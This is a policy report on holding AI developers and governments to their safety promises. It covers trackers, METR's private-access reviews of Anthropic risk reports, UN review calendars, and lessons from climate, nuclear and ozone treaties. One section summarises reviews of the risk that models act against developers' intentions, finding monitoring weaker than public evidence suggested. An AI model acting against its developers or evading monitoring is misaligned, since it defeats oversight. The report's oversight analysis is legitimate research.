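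Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, plans to follow summit promises over a longer period. In *Building Momentum*, written after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, it promised to track what participants agreed in London, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and how far they have implemented it. This would fill the gap between summits that Hickok and colleagues identified.

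Partnership on AI (2026) announced two tools that July. Organisations will record their responsible AI work and its effects in the Global AI Progress Hub. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess those records. The public will be able to use the hub from spring 2027.

The organisation is close to some of the companies it will track. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which all signed in Seoul, were among its founders in 2016. Its partners are contributing entries to the hub and helping to fund the project. A Microsoft executive gave a keynote at its event during the New Delhi summit, and someone from Google DeepMind sat on the panel.

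These ties have advantages, since companies may tell a trusted partner things they would never tell the Midas Project, and a project with steady support is more likely to last. But the hub's records will be self-reports, with the same weaknesses as the answers to the HAIP questionnaire. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, says the field lacks "a verified, shared baseline", yet Partnership on AI does not explain in its announcement who will verify the entries. It calls the annual report independent, and a good test of that will be whether the first edition names any partner that broke a promise.

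### How to judge a tracker

Careful trackers can disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, another independent tracker, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the companies' frameworks, and Meta's had more explicit commitments on some points. Other trackers also consider evidence such as published safety research. Averaging such scores makes little sense, so readers are better off choosing the tracker that measures what they want to know.

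Six checks help to show how far to trust one:

| Check | A good sign | Example from these trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The tracker covers every signatory and promise, or explains its sample | The Midas Project's results cover sixteen companies, although the governments had already added others to the list |
| Scoring rule | The rule shows what would earn each score | The G20's AI rule did this, but set the bar so low that everyone passed |
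| Evidence | Each score has a source and a reason | Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 of theirs |
| Right of reply | Signatories can correct errors, and readers can see what changed | The Toronto researchers accept comments but keep them anonymous, so readers can't see whether a government asked for a better score |
| Funding and ties | The tracker does not depend on those it scores, or discloses that it does | SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which then came third. It disclosed this, but someone else should have scored G42 |
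| Updating | Each score has a date, and the tracker keeps old versions | Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026 |

The scoring rule deserves the most attention, because it can determine the result before anyone collects evidence. A quick test is to imagine the least a signatory could do and still get full marks. If nobody who cared about the promise would be satisfied with that, a high score is little evidence that the signatory kept it.

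### Reviews based on private evidence

A tracker that relies on public documents usually can't tell whether a company does what its framework says. Outsiders with access to private material can judge this better, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section covers the risk that models act against their developer's intentions in situations where the harm could be catastrophic.

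They thought Anthropic was probably right to call this risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a monitoring score based only on that version would have been too high.

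The review still had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call their work "relatively lightweight", relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not examine its systems. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method, not its conclusions. But if a company used its veto, the public might never learn that a critical review existed.

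METR has since had much wider access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR has the resources for such work. According to its funding update, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

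With wider access, METR reached a sharper verdict. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. An outsider with only public documents could seldom challenge a company's judgement about whether its models have crossed its own threshold.

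Readers, however, had less to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's reputation when judging its conclusions, whereas they can check a score by Stelling and colleagues against the quotation behind it.

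Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a bad basis for safety standards. Auditors in other fields use settled methods to check structured claims, but the science of whether people could lose control of AI doesn't yet have settled methods or structured claims. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other researchers can't test their reasoning or develop better methods. The argument is strongest for evidence about how models behave, which many researchers could interpret, and weaker for details that would help an attacker, such as how a company guards its model weights.

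The two kinds of scoring work best together. A public tracker can compare all twenty Seoul signatories by the same rule, and reviewers with private access can check whether a few of them do what their documents promise. But Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies' frameworks zero on committing to let outside reviewers report independently and without suppression. A future commitment could limit redactions to listed categories, such as security details, and give reviewers the right to publish their overall verdict and to say which findings depended on redacted evidence.

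## Setting the review calendar and running a collective review

Assessments of AI companies go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's safety framework in 2025, and the company replaced it in February 2026. An independent tracker can update its page, but an official review needs reports, meetings and often the agreement of dozens of governments. Its designers therefore have to decide well in advance when to hold it, whom to examine, who prepares the evidence and what the review must produce.

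### Choosing the type of review

A fixed review date is hard for signatories to dodge and gives them a deadline. Governments expecting a FATF visit, for example, often completed a risk assessment in the year before it. But important changes can happen between reviews. If a review happens every January and a company releases a far more capable model in February, no official will examine the new model's safeguards for eleven months.

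A review can instead start when a specified event occurs, such as the release of a flagship model or a serious incident. This improves the timing, but signatories can argue about whether the event has happened. For instance, a company might call a new model an update to the old one. The trigger should be something an outsider can observe, such as a model scoring twice as high as the last reviewed model on a fixed set of tasks. An initiative also needs a fixed review date as a backstop, because an incident that a company hides will not trigger a review.

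Whether a review is individual or collective affects what reviewers can find. Suppose ten companies sign the incident-alert promise and each sends 90% of its alerts on time. All ten individual reviews would be favourable. But five other large developers have not signed, and governments are slow to pass the alerts on. A collective review of all fifteen developers finds that, on average, only six (40%) fix a weakness within 30 days of an alert about it, even though the individual reviews were correct.

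Only the collective review can show that the arrangement as a whole isn't working. But without individual reviews, every signatory can agree that combined progress is inadequate and blame the others. The best design uses each signatory's record as evidence in the collective review.

Someone then has to turn those records into a report. Signatories know the most but have an interest in the result, while a secretariat or a group of scientists is more neutral but depends on what signatories disclose. A collective review should at least produce an estimate of how far the signatories are from their common goal, a list of what would close the gap, and a deadline for each signatory to respond. The climate regime does all of this, at least formally.

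### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own emissions pledge and submits a new one every five years. It reports on its progress every two years, and technical experts examine the report. A global stocktake, also held every five years, reviews collective progress and is meant to inform the next pledges.

The first stocktake took about two years. From November 2021 the UN climate secretariat gathered national reports, scientific assessments and other submissions, totalling more than 170,000 pages. Officials and experts discussed the evidence in three rounds of meetings, and the two people who led them published a synthesis in September 2023. Governments then negotiated a political decision at their conference in Dubai that December.

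According to the decision, the world would have to cut emissions by 43% from their 2019 level by 2030 and by 60% by 2035 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Existing pledges would cut them by about 2% by 2030. Even if every government fully kept its pledge, warming would reach 2.1–2.8°C, compared with as much as 4°C in some projections made before the agreement. The decision called on governments to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency by 2030, and moving away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

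The next pledges were due on 10 February 2025, and only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, by the news site Carbon Brief's count. The climate secretariat's report that October covered new pledges from 64 parties, which together produced about 30% of global emissions. Of these parties, 88% wrote that the stocktake had informed their pledges, though such statements are weak evidence that it did. In November 2025, after more pledges had arrived, the secretariat estimated that global emissions would fall by about 12% from their 2019 level by 2035, a fifth of the cut that the stocktake had called for.

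The UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C under the new pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. But about 0.1°C of this improvement came from changes in method, and the programme expected the US withdrawal from the agreement to cancel roughly another 0.1°C. The response to the stocktake was late and much too small, although pledges moved in the right direction.

The response may have been weak partly because the stocktake does not divide the gap among countries. A government can read that the world needs to cut emissions by 60% and conclude that other countries should do most of it. Reviewers can at least calculate the size of the gap, because the parties had agreed on a temperature goal that scientists can convert into emissions. No AI initiative has a comparable goal, so reviewers taking stock of AI safety would have no target to measure the present position against.

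The cycle is also slow. From the first collection of evidence to the deadline for new pledges, it took 39 months.

### Reviews that need consensus

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits most of the world's states to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, pursuing disarmament and sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Its parties hold a four-week review conference about every five years. They customarily adopt the final document by consensus, so any party can block it.

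In 2010 the conference agreed on a plan of 64 actions. No conference since then has agreed on how far the parties have carried it out:

| Conference | What prevented agreement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 (postponed from 2020) | Russia objected to passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its forces had occupied |
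| 2026 | Deadlock over Iran |

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue was responsible each time and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they can't ignore them. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects, so removing Iran from the agenda might just have let another dispute become the decisive one.

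Diplomats' failures to agree on a document have done less damage than one might expect, because the IAEA's inspectors continue to check nuclear material regardless. An AI initiative has no inspectors, so if its review conference ended without a text, there might be no official finding.

The political decision at the climate stocktake in Dubai also needed consensus, but the synthesis of the evidence was already public. A single government could have blocked the decision, but not the finding that the world was off track. AI reviews should also settle the facts and verdicts separately, so that signatories negotiate only over what to do next.

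Majority voting is the other way to get around a veto. It would have produced a document in 2022, but Russia could have dismissed it as its opponents' opinion. In AI, a few states have most of the computing power, so outvoting one of them on future action would achieve little.

### The UN calendar for AI

The UN now has most of the parts of a review cycle for AI, though it didn't design them for that purpose. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus, created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. Both deal only with non-military AI.

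The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

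This restriction leaves the panel some room to review promises. It could report that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework without telling the other eight what to do. The greater obstacle is its mandate to synthesise existing research. It has no power to demand information from companies, so it must rely on the literature.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lasts up to two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and the next will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its main product is a summary that the two co-chairs write themselves, so no government can veto it, as one can under the NPT. However, the summary doesn't commit anyone to anything.

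The 2027 co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job because the resolution also requires them to consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) suggests that whether the Dialogue produces these understandings will depend on what happens in the months before May.

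The statements from Geneva are not encouraging. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares several of them and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The article says universal access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Access would also be fairly easy to measure, for example by the computing time available to researchers in each country. A collective review of access might therefore be possible well before one of safety.

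The third part of the calendar is the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which will probably take place between September and December 2027. The Compact, as quoted in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, puts the review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, as does the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. That session opens in September 2027, and a UN document from December 2025, described in IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, refers to the "2027 high-level meeting". Tanner and colleagues place the review in May 2027, alongside the Dialogue, but that is before the session opens.

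The May Dialogue will therefore take place before the review and inform it. The Secretary-General will also provide a progress report, and the General Assembly may use the review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

Diplomats have yet to settle what the review will cover. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, explains that this depends on co-facilitators whom the President of the General Assembly appoints. He expects a narrow review, limited to the Compact's own promises, to be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant". Its coverage of AI would be short, because two of the Compact's main promises were to create the panel and the Dialogue, and both now exist.

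Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, prefers a wider review that also assesses arrangements such as the G7's Hiroshima code and the OECD's principles. This would give countries outside those groups a say on rules that affect them. However, the G7's members never agreed to answer to the General Assembly for the Hiroshima code. A reasonable compromise would be for the review to describe all the arrangements but assess only the Compact's promises.

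The diplomats could also merge this review with others. The Pact for the Future, the wider agreement that includes the Compact, is due for review by 2028. In a United Nations summary (2025), governments complain of limited resources and fragmented reporting, and the President of the General Assembly recommends linking the two reviews. Small delegations would have fewer reports to write, but the agenda would have to cover the rest of the Pact as well as AI.

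The table compares the UN's arrangements for AI with the two older regimes:

| | Paris Agreement | NPT | UN process on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common goal | A temperature limit | Three broad aims | No measurable goal |
| Evidence on each member | Reports every two years | IAEA inspections and national reports | No regular reports |
| Evidence on the whole | Synthesis of reports and science | Papers from the parties | Panel's annual report and Secretary-General's progress report |
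| Can one state block the result? | The political decision, but not the synthesis | Yes | Not the co-chairs' summary, but perhaps the common understandings |
| Next step | New pledges | None fixed | Not yet decided |

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Speaking in Barbados at the end of a special summit on AI safety, he also asked for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

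He went further the next day at the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and he wanted the companies that build these systems to be held accountable too.

A collective review of AI most obviously lacks common baselines and methods. The November 2027 deadline is also convenient, since it falls during the session that will review the Compact. But no government has promised to meet it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. His successor may have other priorities. After adopting the Compact, governments needed eleven months just to agree on the terms for a panel without powers and a two-day meeting, so twelve months would be very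 fast for a framework with real oversight.

### Why the AI summits keep no record of their promises

The AI summits have produced promises, such as the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, that are more specific than those from the UN process. But no official list shows what signatories promised at each summit and whether they did it.

The main reason is that each host runs its own summit. Britain held the first in 2023, followed by South Korea (with Britain), France and India, and Switzerland will hold the next in Geneva in 2027. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo for Oxford's Martin School, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) explain that the host has generally chosen the guests and agenda and supplied the organisers. They warn that this arrangement can lead to irregular record-keeping and lost knowledge. When a summit ends, its staff move on to other work, and the next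 host has no duty to ask about the promises its predecessor collected.

The audience also changes between summits. The first two had the same 28 participants, while France expected more than 90 countries at its summit, which had a wider agenda that included culture and the future of work. The Seoul companies' deadline fell at the French summit, but the Midas Project, not the French government, checked whether the companies had met it.

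The 2025 memo credits the regular summits with keeping participants "accountable and responsive". It appeared in January, a month before the Seoul deadline, so this was still only a hope. The approaching summit may well have pushed some companies to write a framework, but nobody there was responsible for asking the other companies why they hadn't.

The memo's proposals would deal with most of these problems, but according to Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update from July 2026, the summits were still running much as before:

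| Problem | Proposal in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future hosts are uncertain | Choose each host two years ahead, through bids within a rotating region | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Staff change with the host | Keep a small core team and add the host's own staff | Still an ad hoc secretariat |
| Each host starts a new agenda | Agree on a roadmap for several years, with past, current and next hosts working together | Still host-driven |
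| Little official follow-up between summits | Hold interim meetings of ministers and technical experts to track commitments | The update again calls for technical meetings |

Both papers also propose dividing the summits into two tracks. In the 2025 version, a core group of countries with advanced AI, including the United States and China, would work on governing the most capable systems, and a larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. With a stable core group, companies would at least answer to the same governments each year. The memo recommends including the leading companies in this group, possibly as observers. Two of the memo's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would be one of those companies. Companies should answer questions there, but they shouldn't help decide which of their promises the group examines.

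There is a good case for staying informal, much of which Velasco and colleagues make themselves. Hosts invest money and their leaders' time partly because they can shape the event, and a head of government has less reason to sponsor someone else's agenda. Fixed rules might put off countries that would otherwise attend. A permanent secretariat costs money, takes long negotiations to create and can cause distrust depending on where it is housed. The OECD has the staff to run one, for example, but China is not a member. The early summits also produced results without fixed rules or a permanent secretariat.

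These arguments against a large organisation with power over the agenda don't apply to a public register of promises. The current host could keep the register, listing each promise with its signatory, deadline, evidence and a verdict. It would then pass the register to the next host, who would present it in the first hour of the summit and choose the rest of the agenda freely. Two or three people could do this work. The verdicts would be more difficult, since a host may not want to embarrass a company that it hopes will attend. An outside group could write them instead. Partnership on AI already plans to track the summits' promises, but its ties to several of the companies make it a poor choice for writing the verdicts.

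### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The UN panel's estimate that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months can help designers to set the review calendar. Researchers usually measure this capacity by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. If the doubling time is d months, then over t months capacity grows by

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

For one year, this gives 2^(12 ÷ 7) = 3.3 at the slower pace and 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8 at the faster one. Other periods work the same way:

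| Age of the evidence | Growth if capacity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 23 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

The last row shows that a five-year cycle like the climate regime's is far too slow for anything that depends on what models can do. The row is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even the 39 months from the start of the first stocktake to the new pledges would allow growth by a factor of about 48 to 860.

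Growth like this can make a promise useless without anyone breaking it. Suppose a company promises that a person will check an agent's work at the end of every task. In January the agent can handle tasks that would take a programmer one day, so a person checks each day's worth of work. By the following January it can handle tasks that would take three to eight days, so each human check covers three to eight times as much work, even though the company has kept its promise.

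The delay in publishing a review matters as well as the interval between reviews. If a secretariat collects evidence each January and publishes in July, its readers are relying on 18-month-old evidence just before the next edition appears. Capacity could have grown 6 to 23 times in that period. If the secretariat published in March instead, the evidence would never be more than 14 months old, and the growth would be 4 to 11 times. Hiring a few more analysts to shorten the delay might therefore be better value than holding more meetings.

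Data collection for the Secretary-General's progress report had a target date of 30 June 2026, more than 14 months before the UN review can begin. Any early data on what AI agents can do will be badly out of date by then, though data on internet access will still be useful.

Designers can also turn the formula round. If they decide how much growth they can tolerate before looking again, the maximum age of the evidence is

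maximum age = d × log₂(tolerated growth)

A fourfold limit allows two doublings, which take 14 months if capacity doubles every seven months and 8 months if it doubles every four. A yearly review that takes two months to publish just meets this limit at the slower pace and clearly fails at the faster one. An annual review is therefore the slowest defensible schedule for promises about advanced models, and it needs extra checks in between.

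How well a model does software tasks is only a rough guide to its risk. A model that can do eight times as much is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and its skill in biology or persuasion may grow at a different rate. Many promises also have little to do with capability. For example, a whistleblower channel that worked last year will probably still work now.

### What to review, and when

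The calculation suggests using different intervals for different promises:

| When | What to review |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days of a trigger | Safeguards on a new flagship model, the response to a serious incident, or a change that weakens a safety framework |
| Every year | Companies' figures on testing and alerts, the register of promises, and the thresholds and definitions in the commitments |
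| Every two to four years | National laws, regulators' powers and staff, and help for poorer countries |
| Every five years or more | Effects on people, such as injuries and lives saved |

Triggered reviews have to be small, or they will overwhelm the staff. An examiner could ask only whether the last verdict still holds for the new model. If ten developers each release three flagship models a year and each check takes one examiner two weeks, the checks add up to 60 weeks of work, or less than two full-time jobs. Examiners should pay special attention to thresholds. If a company raises its own danger threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, they should compare the model with both.

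The yearly review would be the collective one. It could run as follows:

1. In January, each signatory sends its figures for the previous year and lists anything that has changed since.
2. By the end of February, the secretariat publishes a draft with a verdict on each promise and an estimate of the collective result. Signatories and outsiders have three weeks to comment.
3. In early April, the secretariat publishes the final version on its own authority, with any objections attached.
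4. In May, the signatories meet to discuss the gaps and what the next commitments should cover. If they can't agree, the chair publishes a list of the points in dispute.
5. By September, each signatory publishes a new commitment or explains why it has not. The secretariat names those that have done neither.

This would fit the UN's 2027 calendar, which has the Dialogue in May and a new General Assembly session in September. But the UN has not assigned anyone to collect companies' figures in January, and many governments would resist being on the list in September. A smaller group, such as the signatories of the Paris Call, could try it first.

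Laws and institutions can be reviewed less often because they change slowly. A new regulator may need a year to hire its staff, so there would be little else to assess in an annual review. Parties to the Council of Europe's convention have two years to submit their first reports, and UNESCO uses a four-year cycle. Both intervals are reasonable for laws and institutions, but too long for a promise about how a company tests its models.

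Effects on people need the longest review interval because serious incidents are rare. Reviewers can put off judging these effects for five years, but they can't put off collecting the data. If nobody records incidents and usage in 2027, the reviewers in 2032 will have no baseline.

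## Deciding what follows a poor review

Naming the signatories that broke their promises may not be enough to change their behavior. The best response depends on why a signatory failed. A small ministry that sent no figures because it has no statistician needs help, while a large company that hid its figures because they looked bad needs a stronger reason to publish them.

### The range of responses

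Suppose a company keeps sending its incident alerts late. The other signatories could respond in at least six ways:

| Response | What would happen to the company | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | The secretariat publishes the number of late alerts | Nobody who matters to the company reads it |
| Duty to explain | The company has 30 days to give its reasons in public | It gives the same vague reasons every year |
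| Action plan | It agrees to dated steps, such as staffing its alert desk at weekends | The steps are easy, or nobody checks them |
| Technical or financial help | Another signatory trains its staff | The company could have complied all along |
| Loss of status or benefits | The initiative suspends its membership | Membership is worth less to the company than compliance costs |
| Measures by third parties | Insurers charge it more, or customers go elsewhere | Outsiders don't trust the finding or don't care |

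Reviewers can combine these responses. An action plan works well with a published finding because the plan turns a general failure into new commitments with dates. Most environmental treaties rely on publicity and help. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl think this approach is very unlikely to influence a state that cares mainly about its own power, since such a state may have joined only to obstruct the others.

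### Help or enforcement

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether help is usually enough. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and officials then follow the rules by routine because weighing the advantages and disadvantages every time would take too much work.

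Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to three other causes. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, so that a government can honestly believe it has complied. The government may lack the money, expertise or control over private firms that compliance requires. Or it may need more time, since a treaty can require changes to a whole industry. Sanctions address none of these causes, and are costly and hard to organise. A treaty can also work without perfect compliance, just as a speed limit can work although most drivers go slightly faster.

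Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments comply because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. Someone who didn't notice the switch might conclude that rehearsals are useless.

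They measure an agreement's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements usually bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A threat to retaliate for two periods can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general rule is that a state must lose at least as much from punishment as it gains from cheating.

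Their best example is oil pollution from tankers. Between 1954 and 1978, ships discharged three to thirty times more oil than the rules allowed. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the equipment was expensive. Detention probably helped a lot, but the new rule was also much easier to check, because an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge at sea.

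Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so they treat states' willingness to comply as a useful assumption. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

Some evidence would still favour one side. Failures concentrated among poor or inexperienced signatories, and ending once they received help, would support Chayes and Chayes. Downs and colleagues would look right if capable signatories kept easy promises but broke difficult ones, or if compliance fell as promises became more demanding while penalties stayed the same.

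The Seoul commitments offer a small test. Twelve of the twenty companies published a safety framework, which requires little sacrifice, but four leading developers later weakened or dropped their promises to pause at danger thresholds, since pausing could put them behind their competitors. None of the four lacks money or expertise, so this fits Downs and colleagues' explanation better. The companies might answer that they had learned more about the risks and no longer believed in the old thresholds. A reviewer could test that answer by checking whether they had also tightened any thresholds that did not get in the way of a release.

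### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and aerosols, and similar chemicals. Every country has since joined. The protocol combines help with penalties, and both sides of the dispute cite it as evidence.

Each government reports its figures every year, and the secretariat compares them with a baseline. The main formula is

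consumption = production + imports − exports

in tonnes weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The original target was to halve CFC consumption from its 1986 level by 2000. In 1990 governments replaced this with a complete phase-out, and they later moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Reporting was poor at first. Four years after the signing, only about half of the members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

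An Implementation Committee of ten governments, which members elect for two years, deals with such failures. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), any government can raise a concern about another, the secretariat can refer a case, or a government can report itself. The Committee looks for "an amicable solution" and recommends a response to the full meeting of members. A government involved in a case cannot help write the recommendation. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the possible responses as assistance, cautions and the suspension of rights under the treaty.

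Money and trade give the Committee much of its influence. Richer members pay for the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. Members also restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, concludes that the Fund and the threat of trade sanctions were the main reasons so many developing countries joined.

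Victor's account of the early cases shows how the tools worked together. In 1993 the Committee invited nine governments to explain why they had not reported their baseline data. Six came, and five of them brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Because Mauritania still sent nothing, the Committee later recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to money from the Fund, and the data arrived within days.

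In 1995 Russia and four other former communist countries announced they would miss the 1996 deadline. The Committee asked for a separate plan from each country that needed one. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, would pay for the work in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine only if the Committee approved their plans. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, but supplied them once its plan depended on them. It stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

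The Committee was less willing to examine the donors. Members owed the Fund $119 million at the time, or 22% of what they had agreed to pay, and Victor found that paying into the Fund was the only major commitment the Committee had never discussed.

### From a caution to a trade ban

North Korea's case shows how far the procedure can go. The country exceeded its 2019 limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs but also damage ozone. It then agreed to a plan with yearly limits, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. The results are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, in ozone-weighted tonnes:

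| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The limits rose in 2024 because the plan returned to the protocol's normal levels. The excess in 2021 was tiny, but the Committee still asked for an explanation, which it never received. After three cautions from the full meeting and five requests from the Committee, members suspended all trade in HCFCs with North Korea in November 2025. The ban ends when North Korea's data show that it is complying again.

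On this timetable, a company or government could ignore a promise about AI for six years before losing anything. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, so the case is weak evidence of how other countries would react to a trade ban.

Most cases end much earlier. The Ozone Secretariat's *list of implementation committee recommendations* records that in 2025 Libya returned to compliance and banned imports of equipment containing HCFCs. Israel reported that it had used 4.33 tonnes, above its limit of 1.6. The Committee asked Israel for a plan by March 2026 and did not threaten a penalty.

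### What the protocol achieved

According to the UN Environment Programme, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances by 2023. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

Developing countries have cut HCFCs faster than required. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) puts their latest consumption at 12,857 ozone-weighted tonnes. That is about 64% below the baseline, while the 2024 limit required a cut of 35%.

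In 2016 members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but warm the climate. Almost all have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries. Members agreed in Kigali in late 2026 to add $695 million to the Fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

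These figures mostly come from governments, but scientists can check some of them by measuring the air. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported emissions of a CFC that almost nobody admitted to producing. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Measurements also show higher emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC, than countries report. NRDC, a US environmental group, cites studies that attribute 20% to 50% of that gap to eastern and northern China.

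Downs and colleagues call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments had ratified it. Their argument works well for the modest targets of 1987 but is much weaker for the complete phase-out and the later cuts in developing countries. But falling prices for substitutes may explain some of the later progress, so we can't tell how much came from the Multilateral Fund or the threat of a trade ban. The protocol does show that a treaty can combine help and penalties without driving members away.

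### What AI lacks

An AI initiative could copy the Committee's procedure fairly easily. The conditions that made it work are much harder to reproduce:

| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Chips and computing power are countable, but the danger also depends on what people do with them |
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Five to ten leading developers, and even fewer suppliers at some steps of chip production |
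| Willingness to report | Every government has a legal duty to report | Companies choose what to publish |
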